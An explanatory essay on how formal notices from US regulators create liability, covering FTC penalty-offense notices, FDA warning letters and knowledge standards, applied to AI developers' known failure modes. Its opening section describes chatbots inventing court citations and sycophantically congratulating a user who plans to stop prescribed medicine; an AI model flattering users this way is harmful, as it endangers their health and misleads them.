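# Formal notice and AI developers' liability for known failure modes

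## What formal notice changes in law

A formal notice is an official, recorded statement to a company that a practice is unlawful or that a hazard exists. US regulators send notices to drug makers, employers and advertisers, and since 2025 officials have also sent warnings to AI developers. Most notices carry no fine, but if the problem comes back, a regulator or an injured customer can use the record to prove that the company knew about it.

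If a government body has told a company that its product fails in a known way, the legal consequences when it fails that way again depend on the legal instrument. Under one area of US trade law, the company becomes liable for large fines that it did not face before. In an injury lawsuit, the notice is evidence, sometimes decisive. Elsewhere, nothing happens until somebody brings a case.

A formal notice about an AI system would usually describe a failure mode, a recognisable way in which the system repeatedly goes wrong. For example, a chatbot asked for court decisions that support an argument may produce a convincing citation to a case that never existed. A chatbot may also congratulate a user who says they feel better and plan to stop taking their prescribed medicine. Researchers call this second failure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth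 or safety. A single invented citation is a mistake, but if the same kind of invention turns up across many users and topics, it is a failure mode that an official could describe in a letter. A developer can often make such a failure rarer but not rule it out, so in a widely used product it is almost certain to recur. The legal argument is then about what the developer knew and what it did about it.

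### What it takes for a company to know

A company has actual knowledge when there is proof that it knew the relevant fact or legal finding. It has constructive knowledge when the law treats it as knowing because a reasonable company would have known. For example, a drug maker whose quality manager read a report of contaminated vials has actual knowledge of the contamination. If nobody at the company opened the report, it may have only constructive knowledge.

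The difference between receiving information and knowing it can decide a case. In *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee et al. v. Sulyma* (2020), a former Intel employee sued the managers of his retirement plans for putting too much money into hedge funds and similar assets. Federal pension law gave him six years to sue, but only three from the date on which he had "actual knowledge" of the breach. The managers had sent him emails pointing to a website with details of the investments, and their records showed that he had visited it repeatedly. He testified that he did not remember reviewing those disclosures and had not known about the hedge funds. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with him, holding that disclosure is relevant evidence but that a person has actual knowledge only if he in fact became aware of the information.

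The case concerned a filing deadline and an employee's disputed knowledge, so it does not settle what a letter from a regulator proves. But the justices relied on the ordinary meaning of "actual", and a company could similarly argue that the letter arrived but nobody who mattered read it. That argument would not be easy to win, because the Court left open the usual ways of proving knowledge, including inference from circumstantial evidence, and still allowed arguments about willful blindness, which is roughly a deliberate effort not to find out. A reply from the company's lawyers would be strong evidence that somebody had read the letter. A company could much more easily deny having read a report on a government website, so an official has good reason to address a notice to a named executive and ask for an answer.

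Because a company knows things only through people, the law must also determine whose knowledge counts. Under the Maine Legislature's *Knowledge and Notice* provision, part of the state's partnership law, this depends on whether reasonable diligence would have brought the information to the individual conducting the transaction. An organisation exercises that diligence if it maintains reasonable routines for passing on significant information and its people reasonably comply with them. Employees need to pass information on only if doing so is part of their regular duties or they have reason to know that the information would materially affect the transaction.

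AI developers could easily face the same problem, although one state's partnership law does not govern them. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model encourages users to stop their medication, but the result never reaches the team that decides on the launch. Under a test like Maine's, much would depend on whether the company had a working routine for reporting such results to decision-makers. Under a strict actual-knowledge test, the two sides could spend months arguing over who had read the result. A notice sent to the chief executive would prevent most of that argument.

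Statutes differ in how much knowledge they require, sometimes from one paragraph to the next. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), a case about debt collectors, the Supreme Court cited penalty provisions in the Federal Trade Commission Act that cover "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". Under the second half of that phrase, the government can win without showing that anyone read anything. The neighbouring provision on penalty offenses lacks that second half. It covers practices that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has already condemned in a litigated order against somebody else. In *The Case for Resurrecting the FTC Act's Penalty Offense Authority*, Chopra and Levine (2021) call its knowledge standard the most exacting in the Act. Both men had senior roles at the FTC and were arguing for more use of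 the provision, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty of meeting it.

### Four effects of a notice

Besides proving knowledge, a notice can raise the penalty for what the company does next. Regulators often have few ways to penalize a first offender. According to the Justice Department's *Jerman v. Carlisle, McNellie, Rini, Kramer & Ulrich LPA* brief, the FTC generally answers violations of debt-collection law with orders to stop or with injunctions, and civil penalties become available once the violator has acted with the required knowledge. Chopra and Levine cite the FTC's 2012 case against Wyndham Hotels over lax protection of customers' data, which the company eventually settled without paying anything.

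Third, formal notice triggers a deadline. Without one, a company that is slow to fix a fault can always say it is working on the problem. Once the deadline has passed, the delay is easy to prove. Fourth, notice informs the public, including customers, journalists, competitors, and the lawyers of people already harmed.

Publicity also determines whom a notice can deter. The European Commission's *General deterrence vs. specific deterrence*, a page on traffic policing, distinguishes the effect of punishment on the drivers police catch from the effect of the threat of punishment on everyone else. For companies, specific deterrence is the effect of a sanction or notice on the company that receives it, and general deterrence is its effect on other companies that learn of it. A private letter to one AI developer can deter only that developer, and it would not give a rival actual knowledge of anything.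 If the regulator publishes the letter, an injured user can at least argue that a reasonable rival would have read it and checked its own product.

Four kinds of formal notice are common in US practice. In a penalty-offense notice, the FTC lists practices it has already condemned. In a warning letter, a regulator says it believes the recipient is breaking the law and asks for correction. Published findings include inspection results and press releases about named offenders. An official fault list is a government catalogue of specific defects, sometimes with dates for repair.

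| Instrument | Proves knowledge | Raises the penalty | Starts a deadline | Informs the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty-offense notice | Yes, of the law | Yes | No | Partly: the FTC posts the text, but receipt is no accusation |
| Warning letter | Yes, of the alleged violation | Not by itself | Yes, for a reply | Yes, if the regulator publishes it |
| Published finding | Mostly constructive knowledge | No | No | Yes |
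| Official fault list | Mostly constructive knowledge | Only if another rule adds a penalty | Yes, for organisations that must follow it | Yes |

Each of the four kinds of notice has limits. The penalty-offense notice puts the most money at stake, but the FTC stresses that sending one does not mean it has reason to believe the recipient is breaking the law, so the notice reveals little about the company. A warning letter makes a direct accusation but has less legal force. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) describes the agency's warning letters as "informal and advisory" and states that they do not commit it to enforcement action.

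A company should not infer much from the absence of a notice, either. The FDA has no general legal duty to warn anyone before it acts. It may act without a warning letter if, for instance, a violation is flagrant or presents a reasonable possibility of injury or death. Penalty offenses are different because the government must prove knowledge before a court can impose a fine.

### Notice of law and notice of fact

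A regulator can give a company notice of law, by telling it that a practice is illegal, or notice of fact, by telling it that a product causes a particular harm. The FTC's penalty-offense notices are almost entirely notice of law, since the agency can send one without having looked at the recipient's conduct. The FDA's manual contains an example of notice of fact. Under the rules on radiation from electronic products, the agency must notify the manufacturer in writing when it discovers a product with a radiation safety defect. An ordinary warning letter usually combines the two, stating what the regulator found and which legal requirement the company broke.

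The distinction matters because courts usually disregard whether a defendant knew the law. In *Jerman*, a law firm and one of its lawyers had misread the federal statute on debt collection. The Supreme Court held that a violation resulting from such a mistake could not count as unintentional, and cited the maxim that ignorance of the law excuses nobody. The FDA likewise presumes that officials of the firms it regulates are fully aware of their responsibilities.

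Notice of law therefore matters mainly where Congress has made knowledge of the law relevant. Congress did so for the FTC's civil penalties, which the Supreme Court cited as a contrast in *Jerman*, and for copyright registration. In *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L. P.* (2022), the Court held that a good-faith misunderstanding of copyright law can save a registration that contains an error. It added that courts need not believe every claim of ignorance, and that willful blindness may support a finding of actual knowledge of the law too.

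A maker can hardly guard against a danger it had no way of discovering, so what it knew, or should have known, about its product is often central to a lawsuit over harm.

AI failure modes mostly call for notice of fact. Few developers would defend a right to mislead or endanger their customers. They are far more likely to dispute whether the model behaves as alleged, how often it does so, and whether the current version still does. A notice that only restated the law against deception would not address these questions. A useful notice would have to name the model and version, describe the tests or incidents, and give enough detail for the developer to reproduce the failure.

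Developers replace their models often, and a notice about one version does not prove that its successor has the same fault. But it does make it hard for the developer to explain why nobody checked the new one. Notice of law raises a similar problem. Chopra and Levine point out that a defendant in a penalty-offense case can contest whether its conduct is similar enough to the conduct the FTC condemned earlier. An order against a salesperson's false promises, for example, might be a poor match for a chatbot that flatters its users.

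### Why a notice needs enforcement behind it

Suppose a practice earns a company $2 million. Without notice, the regulator can only order the company to stop, so the company keeps the $2 million even if it is caught. The FTC has been in roughly this position with many first offenders since April 2021, when, as Chopra and Levine recount, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its preferred provision to recover money.

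Now suppose the company has received notice, and a court could fine it $50,000 for each violation. With 1,000 violations, it faces up to $50 million. Whether the practice still pays depends on the chance that anyone enforces the law:

- At a 10% chance of enforcement, the expected penalty is 0.10 × $50 million = $5 million. That exceeds the $2 million gain, and the practice does not pay.
- At a 2% chance, the expected penalty is 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million, and the practice pays.

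The company breaks even when the chance of enforcement is 4%, which is the gain divided by the maximum penalty. Before the notice there was no break-even point, because even certain enforcement would not have taken away anything the company had already earned. Notice strengthens the effect of enforcement but cannot replace it, because with no chance of enforcement the expected fine is zero, whatever the maximum penalty.

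The $50,000 figure is close to the actual maximum for a penalty offense, which the federal regulation *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (eCFR, 2025) sets at $53,088 per violation. The maximum normally rises with inflation each January, but in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left a gap in the price data.

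A court may impose far less than the maximum, since judges must weigh the company's culpability, its history and its ability to pay, among other things. If the court in the example imposed a tenth of the maximum, the penalty would be $5 million and the break-even chance would rise from 4% to 40%. Chopra and Levine report that when Google settled a 2012 case over an alleged breach of an earlier order, the FTC estimated the penalty at more than five times what the company had gained. A penalty of exactly five times the gain outweighs it only if the chance of enforcement is above 20%, and Chopra and Levine describe the likelihood of being caught as usually very low.

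The arithmetic assumes a company that cares only about expected profit, but many firms obey rules out of duty or to protect their reputation, even when enforcement is unlikely. A notice may also slightly raise the chance of enforcement, since it gives the regulator ready evidence of what the company knew. But notices are easy to send, while the agency has few investigators to follow them up. If it can bring 20 cases a year and 200 companies continue the practice after receiving notice, each faces a 10% chance of a case. If it sends many more notices and 1,000 companies continue, the chance falls to 2%, and the practice in the example becomes profitable again.

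## FTC notices of penalty offenses

Between October 2021 and April 2023, the FTC sent roughly 2,500 notices of penalty offenses to advertisers, for-profit colleges and companies that sell ways of earning money. It has since brought a few cases against recipients, which give some idea of what the most expensive kind of notice does in practice. The legal authority for the notices dates from 1975, and FTC commissioners have disagreed about how it works.

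### How a practice becomes a penalty offense

Section 5(m)(1)(B) of the FTC Act allows fines for a first offense when somebody else has already lost a case over the same practice.

That earlier case must have gone through the FTC's own administrative system, where an administrative law judge hears the evidence and the commissioners can review the result. It must also have ended in a final cease-and-desist order. A consent order, in which a company settles without a ruling against it, does not count, which excludes many cases because the FTC settles so often. Chopra and Levine note that a default order, issued against a company that never defended itself, may count.

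The commissioners must also have determined in that case that a particular practice was unfair or deceptive. Lawyers call the result a predicate order because any later penalty depends on it. If another company engages in the same practice after the order becomes final, with actual knowledge that the practice is unfair or deceptive and unlawful, the government can ask a federal court to fine that company.

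Suppose the FTC won a case in 1971 against a business that exaggerated what its salespeople could earn. In 2021 it sends a copy of the decision to a ride-hailing company, and in 2022 that company exaggerates what its drivers earn. The government can now seek a penalty, even though the company had nothing to do with the 1971 case and may never have been in trouble with the FTC. The age of the order doesn't prevent this. According to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024), the notice on money-making opportunities summarized cases that the FTC decided between 1941 and 1980.

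The section doesn't require the FTC to send a notice. The agency could prove knowledge in other ways, and Chopra and Levine mention businesses under investigation that have boasted of knowing the relevant FTC orders. But a notice is the simplest proof, and it makes it much harder for a company to claim it didn't know. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call to Discuss Law Review Article* (2021), Levine imagined a company saying the notice got lost in the mail.

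The court must also decide the facts afresh, without deferring to the FTC, including whether the new conduct is similar enough to the old. The defendant can argue that the FTC was wrong to condemn the practice originally, a right that Congress clarified in 1994. So the FTC may have to successfully defend a 1971 decision about radio parts before it can fine a company for an advertisement on a phone. Chopra and Levine, who want the FTC to use the power more, describe these protections as exceptional.

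The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, although the FTC's page about the notices still shows an older figure, $50,120. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, each day counts as a separate violation. If so, a deceptive advertisement that runs for 100 days exposes a company to penalties of up to $5.3 million.

### Early use and long neglect

Congress added Section 5(m)(1)(B) in the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975, along with other powers to recover money, because the FTC's ordinary orders let companies keep the money they had made from violations and did little to deter them. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the agency, called the orders "scandalously weak", and Senator Warren Magnuson compared them to a slap on the wrist. One former chairman suggested calling Section 5(m)(1)(B) the "instant penalty" section.

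The FTC set up a task force the same year to work out how to prove that a company had actual knowledge. It settled on serving companies with the relevant decisions and a synopsis of them. In 1976 the agency tried this with dozens of businesses. It then investigated whether they had changed their practices, and in 1977 announced its first penalty cases under the program.

Chopra and Levine report from internal FTC records that the agency notified more than 2,000 firms within about five years, in businesses as different as car rental, cosmetics and door-to-door selling. Ferguson (2024) counted at least 18 synopses between 1975 and 1983 in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Some were very specific. In one, the FTC told furriers that they must disclose on the invoice when they had bleached or dyed a fur.

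Use of the power collapsed in the 1980s. Chopra and Levine blame James C. Miller III, who became chairman in 1981, wanted the FTC to concentrate on small-scale fraud, and supported deep cuts. The staff fell from 1,719 in 1980 to 894 in 1989. Ferguson attributes the decline mainly to the agency's growing reliance on another part of the Act, Section 13(b), but also to *Hopkins Dodge*, a 1988 court defeat. The last of the old synopses he counted dates from 1983, so that defeat can hardly have started the decline, though it may well have discouraged a revival.

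Section 13(b) allows the FTC to ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to stop. For decades judges also let the agency use it to recover customers' losses or a company's illegal gains. Getting money this way was much easier than searching for an old order and proving what the defendant knew, but the FTC could not use Section 13(b) to punish a company. Levine said on the 2021 call that a company that took $100 from consumers would lose $100 at worst.

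Ferguson found only two uses of the penalty offense power between 1988 and 2021. One was a 2004 settlement with the sellers of the *Girls Gone Wild* videos over unauthorized shipping and billing, and the other concerned bamboo.

### Rayon sold as bamboo

In the late 2000s the FTC found that shops across the country were selling rayon textiles as "bamboo." Shoppers think of bamboo as good for the environment, but manufacturers use harsh chemicals to make rayon. The agency began in 2009 with orders against a few sellers, who paid nothing. Because the towels and shirts worked well, each customer's financial loss would have been hard to measure.

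In February 2010 the FTC wrote to 78 retailers, including Wal-Mart, Target and Kmart, warning that they might be breaking the law and enclosing a synopsis of an earlier litigated decision. In January 2013 four large retailers agreed to pay penalties totaling $1.26 million. Ferguson's count omits a second round in December 2015, when Nordstrom, J.C. Penney, Bed Bath & Beyond and Backcountry.com agreed to pay a total of $1.3 million.

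Levine said in February 2021 that people inside the FTC saw the campaign as very successful and compliance as much better than ten years earlier. In April 2022, the agency announced settlements over the same practice with Kohl's, for $2.5 million, and Walmart, for $3 million.

The FTC warned Walmart by name in 2010 and twelve years later accused it of doing what the warning described. That warning made Walmart a repeat case for the purposes of notice, even though it was not among the retailers that paid to settle in 2013 or 2015. The $3 million Walmart paid was about three minutes of its worldwide sales, although a fairer comparison would be with what it earned from the mislabeled products.

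Levine may still have been right about the market as a whole. Ten retailers have paid penalties over bamboo claims, which is about one in eight recipients of the 2010 letters if all ten had received one. The rest may have fixed their labels, never had a problem, or escaped attention. The case was also unusually well suited to this kind of notice, because laboratory tests can show what a fabric is made of and the old decision covered almost exactly the same false claim.

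### The revival after AMG Capital

The Supreme Court's unanimous ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (April 2021) ended the FTC's ability to obtain monetary relief under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The law firm Cooley describes the main alternative, Section 19, as an arduous workaround. The agency must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative system, then show in federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

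Penalty offenses let the FTC skip the first stage, because it had already won the administrative case against another party decades earlier. Chopra, then a commissioner, and Levine had been promoting the idea since 2020. In October 2021 the FTC sent notices to for-profit colleges, to more than 700 companies about fake reviews and misleading endorsements, and to more than 1,100 businesses about false promises of earnings. In April 2023 it sent another to almost 700 companies about unsupported product claims. A fifth notice covered the misuse of confidential information.

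The college cases show why the agency wanted a stronger deterrent. An order against one school had not protected students at other schools or, in the long run, even at the same school. In 1980 the agency took action against the owner of DeVry, a chain of technical schools, for misleading students about their job prospects. In 2016 DeVry agreed to a $100 million settlement over the same kind of claim.

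The first case to use the new notices came in November 2022. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *The FTC's Newly Rediscovered Penalty Offense Authority*, the FTC alleged that DK Automation had promised "big returns" on cryptocurrency and other schemes after receiving a notice. The company and its owners accepted a $53 million judgment, but the FTC suspended all but $2.6 million because they could not pay.

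WealthPress, which sold investment advice, followed in January 2023. Its advertisements offered customers the chance to make "$24,840 or more every single week". The company agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty and refund more than $1.2 million. According to Kelley Drye's *Two Firsts for FTC Civil Penalty Enforcement*, this was the first time the FTC had obtained civil penalties from a recipient of the money-making notice. The FTC also relied on a law about automatically renewing subscriptions, which carries its own penalties, so the notice was not the only basis for a fine.

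Lyft, by contrast, was a large, well-known defendant that could afford to pay. In 2021, when it was short of drivers, it advertised that people in New Jersey could earn up to $34 an hour, though the median there was $25 (Khan, 2024, *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*). The advertised rates reflected what the top fifth of drivers earned. Lyft also offered "earnings guarantees", including one of at least $975 for 45 rides over a weekend. Many drivers took this to be a bonus on top of their fares, but Lyft would only make up the difference if the fares came to less.

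Lyft drivers had been complaining since at least January 2021, and by May Lyft's staff were passing the complaints up the company. The FTC sent Lyft its notice on October 26, and in November Lyft revised the guarantee advertisements. The notice or the complaints may have prompted the change. The new versions still confused people, and thousands of complaints continued to arrive each month.

The case took another three years. In October 2024 the commissioners voted 3–2 to accept a settlement, and the Justice Department announced that a court had ordered Lyft to pay a $2.1 million civil penalty. That equals the maximum penalty for about 40 violations. The advertising campaign had increased inquiries from potential drivers by about 24%.

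Handy, which finds work for cleaners and other tradespeople, received the same notice in October 2021. Mintz's *Handy, But Not Quite “Up to” Snuff* reports that the FTC demanded information in 2022 and filed its complaint in January 2025, alleging that Handy had kept running advertisements for pay that almost no one earned. Handy settled for $2.95 million, which went to refunds.

### Cases against notices

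The FTC does not appear to publish a full list of cases that rest on the new notices. At least seven complaints invoked them.

| Company | Case announced | What else supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DK Automation | November 2022 | Several other statutes and rules |
| WealthPress | January 2023 | The law on renewing subscriptions |
| Arise | July 2024 | The FTC's rule on business opportunities |
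| CarShield | July 2024 | The FTC's rule on telemarketing |
| Care.com | August 2024 | The law on renewing subscriptions |
| Lyft | October 2024 | Nothing else that carried a penalty |
| Handy | January 2025 | New York's attorney general sued alongside the FTC |

Seven cases from roughly 2,500 notices is about one case for every 350 notices. The true number of cases is probably somewhat higher, because Holyoak wrote of "numerous" complaints and named only three as examples. The number of companies is lower than the number of notices, since some companies received more than one. Neither correction would bring the rate close to that of the bamboo letters.

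A deceptive company's chance of facing a case may be higher than one in 350, because many recipients had presumably done nothing wrong and others may have corrected their advertisements after receiving a notice. The relevant figure for deterrence is the proportion of companies that faced a case among those that kept deceiving people, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many kept doing so.

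Officials have claimed good compliance from the start. Patricia Bailey, a Republican commissioner, told a House committee in 1982 that the early notices were an extremely effective and efficient way to enforce the law. Levine quoted her with approval and added the view of colleagues who remembered the bamboo campaign. They all knew the program well, but they were also defending or promoting it, and neither claim included a compliance rate. The follow-up investigations of the 1970s could have produced one. A proper test would compare the advertising of recipients with that of similar companies that got no notice, before and after the mailing.

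The table also shows that the notices have rarely been the only basis for recovering money. Holyoak supported the Arise, CarShield and Care.com cases because each had another sound basis. Kirkland & Ellis made a similar point about DK Automation, arguing that a company has little reason to fight one extra legal theory when it owes the money anyway. The Lyft penalty, which depended entirely on the notice, was the one that split the commission.

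### How similar the old case must be

Ferguson and Holyoak voted against the Lyft settlement. Ferguson agreed that the earnings guarantees were deceptive, but objected that the FTC had never condemned what Lyft did and so could not fine the company for it.

The argument depends on the word "such" in the statute, which allows a penalty when a company engages in "such act or practice" as the FTC has already found unlawful. Ferguson reads this as the same conduct, or something substantially similar. If a general finding against misleading people about earnings were enough, almost any deceptive advertisement about pay would qualify. The requirement of an earlier determination would then have no effect, because deception is illegal anyway.

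The complaint against Lyft did not name a predicate order. Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, supplied one in the majority's statement. It was a 1971 case against Universal Electronics, which had recruited people to sell radio and television tubes with the claim that they "can earn up to $400 a month". Ferguson replied that the decision contained nothing about how many people must reach a figure before a company can put "up to" in front of it.

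Ferguson also noted that FTC orders often forbid conduct that is legal in itself, to keep an offender well away from its past violations, which lawyers call "fencing in". A prohibition in an old order is therefore poor evidence that the FTC found the conduct unlawful, and the agency must look for that finding in the decision that accompanied the order.

Holyoak worried more that the FTC could in effect write a rule for the whole market by summarizing old cases, sending the summary to thousands of companies and then fining them. Congress requires the FTC to hold hearings and conduct economic analysis before it makes many of its rules, but not before it sends a notice.

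Khan thought the two were inventing requirements. The statute does not mention products or industries, and in Khan's view the practice of promising people pay they were unlikely to get was the same in 1971 as in 2021. Workers who sold vacuum tubes on commission then were like gig workers now. All five commissioners then in office had voted to issue the money-making notice.

Both sides can cite court decisions. In *United States v. Hopkins Dodge* (1988), the FTC relied on four old orders to seek penalties from a car dealership over its credit practices. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the penalties. Three of the orders contained no specific determination that any practice was unfair or deceptive. The fourth did, but the conduct it covered was not similar enough to the dealership's.

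Khan attributes the result in that case to the missing findings. The FTC's next step supports this reading, because it reopened two of the old cases to add the findings, which would have been pointless if a difference between industries had ruled out using those orders. The attempt failed in 1990, when the FTC concluded that Congress had not meant breaches of the credit rules to count automatically as unfair or deceptive. But Khan's reading explains only the orders that lacked findings. The rejection of the fourth order for lack of similarity still supports Ferguson's position.

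Khan's best authority is *FTC v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1983), about the labeling of down-filled products. Sears argued that the FTC needed an earlier determination about the particular acts in question, but a federal court in Colorado found no such narrow requirement in the statute. The decision is unpublished, so it carries less weight than *Hopkins Dodge*. Holyoak also noted that the judge refused to rule for the FTC without a trial because the facts about Sears's knowledge of the law were still unsettled, which suggests that a company may still be able to dispute what it knew after receiving a notice.

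Both sides have a point, and the answer probably differs between Lyft's two campaigns. The notice had warned specifically against overstating earnings by failing to disclose conditions that limit them, which fairly describes the guarantees. It is harder to argue that Lyft had actual knowledge that the "up to" advertisements were unlawful. Two of the five commissioners, Ferguson and Holyoak, believed they were lawful because one driver in five did earn that much.

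No court has resolved the dispute, because Lyft and Handy both settled. In Handy, Ferguson again objected that the FTC had pointed to a list of cases instead of identifying a predicate order. He is now chairman of the FTC, and under him the agency is likely to want a much closer match between a company's conduct and an earlier order before it asks for a penalty.

### Intuit and the supply of new orders

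If old orders must closely match the conduct at issue, the FTC needs new orders for new kinds of deception, and a court made those orders much harder to get in March 2026.

Intuit advertised its TurboTax software as free, although the free edition was open only to people with "simple" tax returns, which most Americans do not have. The FTC first sued in federal court in California but failed to obtain a preliminary injunction. It then dropped the suit and brought the case before its own administrative law judge. The FTC won and issued an order restricting for 20 years how Intuit could describe any of its products as free.

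The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the order. *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission* (Jones, 2026) relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from trying fraud cases before its own judges when it sought fines. The Constitution gives the judicial power to the courts. Congress can let an agency decide certain matters of public right, such as patents or immigration, but claims that courts traditionally heard must stay with the courts.

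The judges found that deceptive advertising resembles the old legal wrongs of fraud and deceit, because both kinds of claim concern a false statement that matters to the buyer, and the FTC had described Intuit's conduct in the language of fraud. The FTC argued that the claims differ because it need not prove that the advertiser meant to deceive or that anyone lost money, but the judges thought these differences technical. They held that Congress can make such a claim easier to prove but cannot move it out of the courts.

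The FTC can still sue a deceptive advertiser in federal court and have the advertisements stopped. But Section 5(m)(1)(B) requires a determination by the commission in an administrative case, so a court ruling against one advertiser would not expose others to penalties under that section, even if the agency sent them copies of the ruling. This limit matters most for practices too new to be covered by an earlier commission order, including much of what AI products do.

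The ruling binds only one circuit, but it may affect companies based elsewhere, because a company can seek review of an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. Intuit, a California company, sought review in a Southern circuit, and any national advertiser could do the same.

The judges limited their decision to deceptive advertising, and Kelley Drye considers the FTC's power over other unfair or deceptive practices an open question. Cooley suggests that the agency might rely more on claims of unfairness, which have no obvious origin in the law of fraud. The judges also did not rule on orders from earlier decades. Future defendants will presumably argue that the FTC had no power to make the findings in those orders either, and they can raise that argument through their right to challenge an earlier determination.

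In a letter on June 9, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) told the Speaker of the House that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The department noted that the decision's reasoning largely followed *Jarkesy* and that the government had not fully developed its arguments about the difference between a fine and an order to stop. The decision was also narrow and left the FTC free to bring deceptive-advertising claims in federal court.

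Cooley had predicted that the FTC would respond by issuing many more penalty offense notices, since the old orders had become more valuable. There is little sign that it has done so. In July 2026 the agency's website listed the same five recent notices that Holyoak had cited in 2024.

The FTC has kept writing to companies, though. In October 2026 it announced letters warning hospitals against deceptive pricing (FTC, 2026). The following month it wrote to 25 companies that market health plans or find customers for insurers, according to *FTC issues warning letters over deceptive marketing as ACA enrollment opens* (Minemyer, 2026).

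Some recent FTC letters rest on laws that require no predicate order. In February 2026, the FTC wrote to 13 data brokers, citing a 2024 statute that protects Americans' data from foreign adversaries. Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* describes letters sent to ten companies in December 2025 about a rule against fake and misleading reviews. Implied knowledge is enough for a penalty when a company breaches such a rule.

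## FDA warning letters

Unlike the FTC's penalty-offense notices, a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration does not expose the recipient to a new fine. The FDA still relies heavily on these letters, sending hundreds in a typical year to drug factories, food warehouses, medical device makers and websites that sell flavored e-cigarettes. Several groups of researchers have studied how recipients responded, and the results vary widely. In the 1990s, almost nine in ten firms promptly wrote back to describe their corrections, but nearly a third of one group of supplements were still on sale in 2022, years after the FDA had objected to them.

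### From inspection to close-out

A warning letter typically follows an inspection. If inspectors find objectionable conditions, such as rodent droppings or careless handling of pesticides, they list them on Form FDA-483 and give it to the firm's top manager. The firm can start fixing the problems at once. Officials then decide whether the violations are significant enough for a warning letter. Under the FDA's procedures manual, significant violations are those that may lead to enforcement unless the firm corrects them promptly. The FDA can also send a letter without an inspection. Li and Gibbs's *Inside Warning Letters* describes a 2021 case in which the agency reviewed the website of a company called Marci Beauty and sent the letter the same day.

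FDA staff address the letter to the highest-ranking company official they can identify and keep proof of delivery. They describe the violation, cite the law and ask for a written reply, usually within 15 working days. The reply should set out each corrective step, with a completion date and supporting documents. A company that thinks it has not broken the law can explain why in its reply.

The FDA then checks whether the firm has corrected the violations, usually by inspecting again. If the firm has corrected them and the FDA finds no other significant violations, the agency sends a close-out letter, a practice that dates from September 2009. A promise to make corrections isn't enough. A firm that fails to make them may face seizure of its goods, an injunction, fines or prosecution, but none of these is automatic. For example, the FDA may decide against a seizure because the firm's stock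 is below the agency's threshold.

The letters are officially meant to achieve voluntary compliance and to establish "prior notice". The FDA explained in the 2008 edition of its manual that prior notice helps it show in a later case that the people responsible kept breaking the law after a warning. If a firm has already promised to fix everything, a letter may do little for compliance, but officials can still send one to put the warning on record and make sure top management understands how serious the problem is.

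### No appeal against a letter

Because a warning letter has so little legal force, its recipient generally can't challenge it in court. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered such a challenge in *Holistic Candlers and Consumers Association v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012). The case concerned ear candles, which are hollow tubes of waxed fabric that users place in an ear and light at the other end. In February 2010 the FDA wrote to 15 makers and distributors that it considered the candles unapproved medical devices, since their sellers promised relief from allergies, headaches and ear infections. It had also received reports of burns and ruptured eardrums. One company met FDA officials but never sent the response they were expecting. It joined others in a lawsuit, arguing that the agency had in effect outlawed their product.

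The judges upheld the dismissal of the case. Under federal administrative law, a company can challenge an agency's action only if it is final, meaning that the agency has finished making its decision and the decision settles rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The FDA had offered to evaluate whatever the makers submitted and had not ordered them to do anything. The court held that a warning letter "compels action by neither the recipient nor the agency". According to FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Holistic Candler’s Lawsuit*, almost every court to consider the question has reached the same result.

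The wording of a letter can affect whether it is final and whether its recipient can sue. The judges distinguished a 1986 case in which the Environmental Protection Agency had written to pesticide makers, stating unequivocally that it could require new labels without a fuller procedure. That position was final, and the makers could sue. An official who wants to warn a company without prompting a lawsuit therefore has a reason to write tentatively, as the FDA did when it told the candle makers what "appears" to be the case and what "may" follow. But the company can later argue that the official only raised a suspicion.

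A recipient that believes the FDA is wrong has few options. The agency publishes its letters and takes them down only if it rescinds or amends them. The company can ask the FDA to post its reply, or wait for an enforcement case that may never come. The candle makers objected to this, but the court held that the threat of having to defend a future case was not enough to let them sue.

### What notice adds when the law does not require knowledge

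Executives of companies that the FDA regulates can be guilty of a crime they neither took part in nor knew about. The U.S. Supreme Court established the breadth of this liability, now known as the Park doctrine, in *United States v. Park* (1975). A warning letter still played an important part in the case, even though the liability doesn't depend on a warning.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found rat and mouse droppings in the Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. By March 1972 conditions there had improved, but inspectors still found rodent-contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him,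 and the court fined him $50 on each of five counts.

An appeals court overturned the conviction, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, 6–3. Prosecutors need to show only that an executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. The executive can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent or correct it, since the law does not require the impossible.

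The appeals court had also thought the jury should not have heard about the 1970 letter, which concerned a warehouse in a different city. The Supreme Court disagreed because largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in both places, so the letter had put Park on notice that he could not rely on them. The justices also observed that juries may want more evidence than corporate bylaws before they find someone culpable. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Park knew anything, but the letter helped them answer his most sympathetic defense, that he had relied on his employees.

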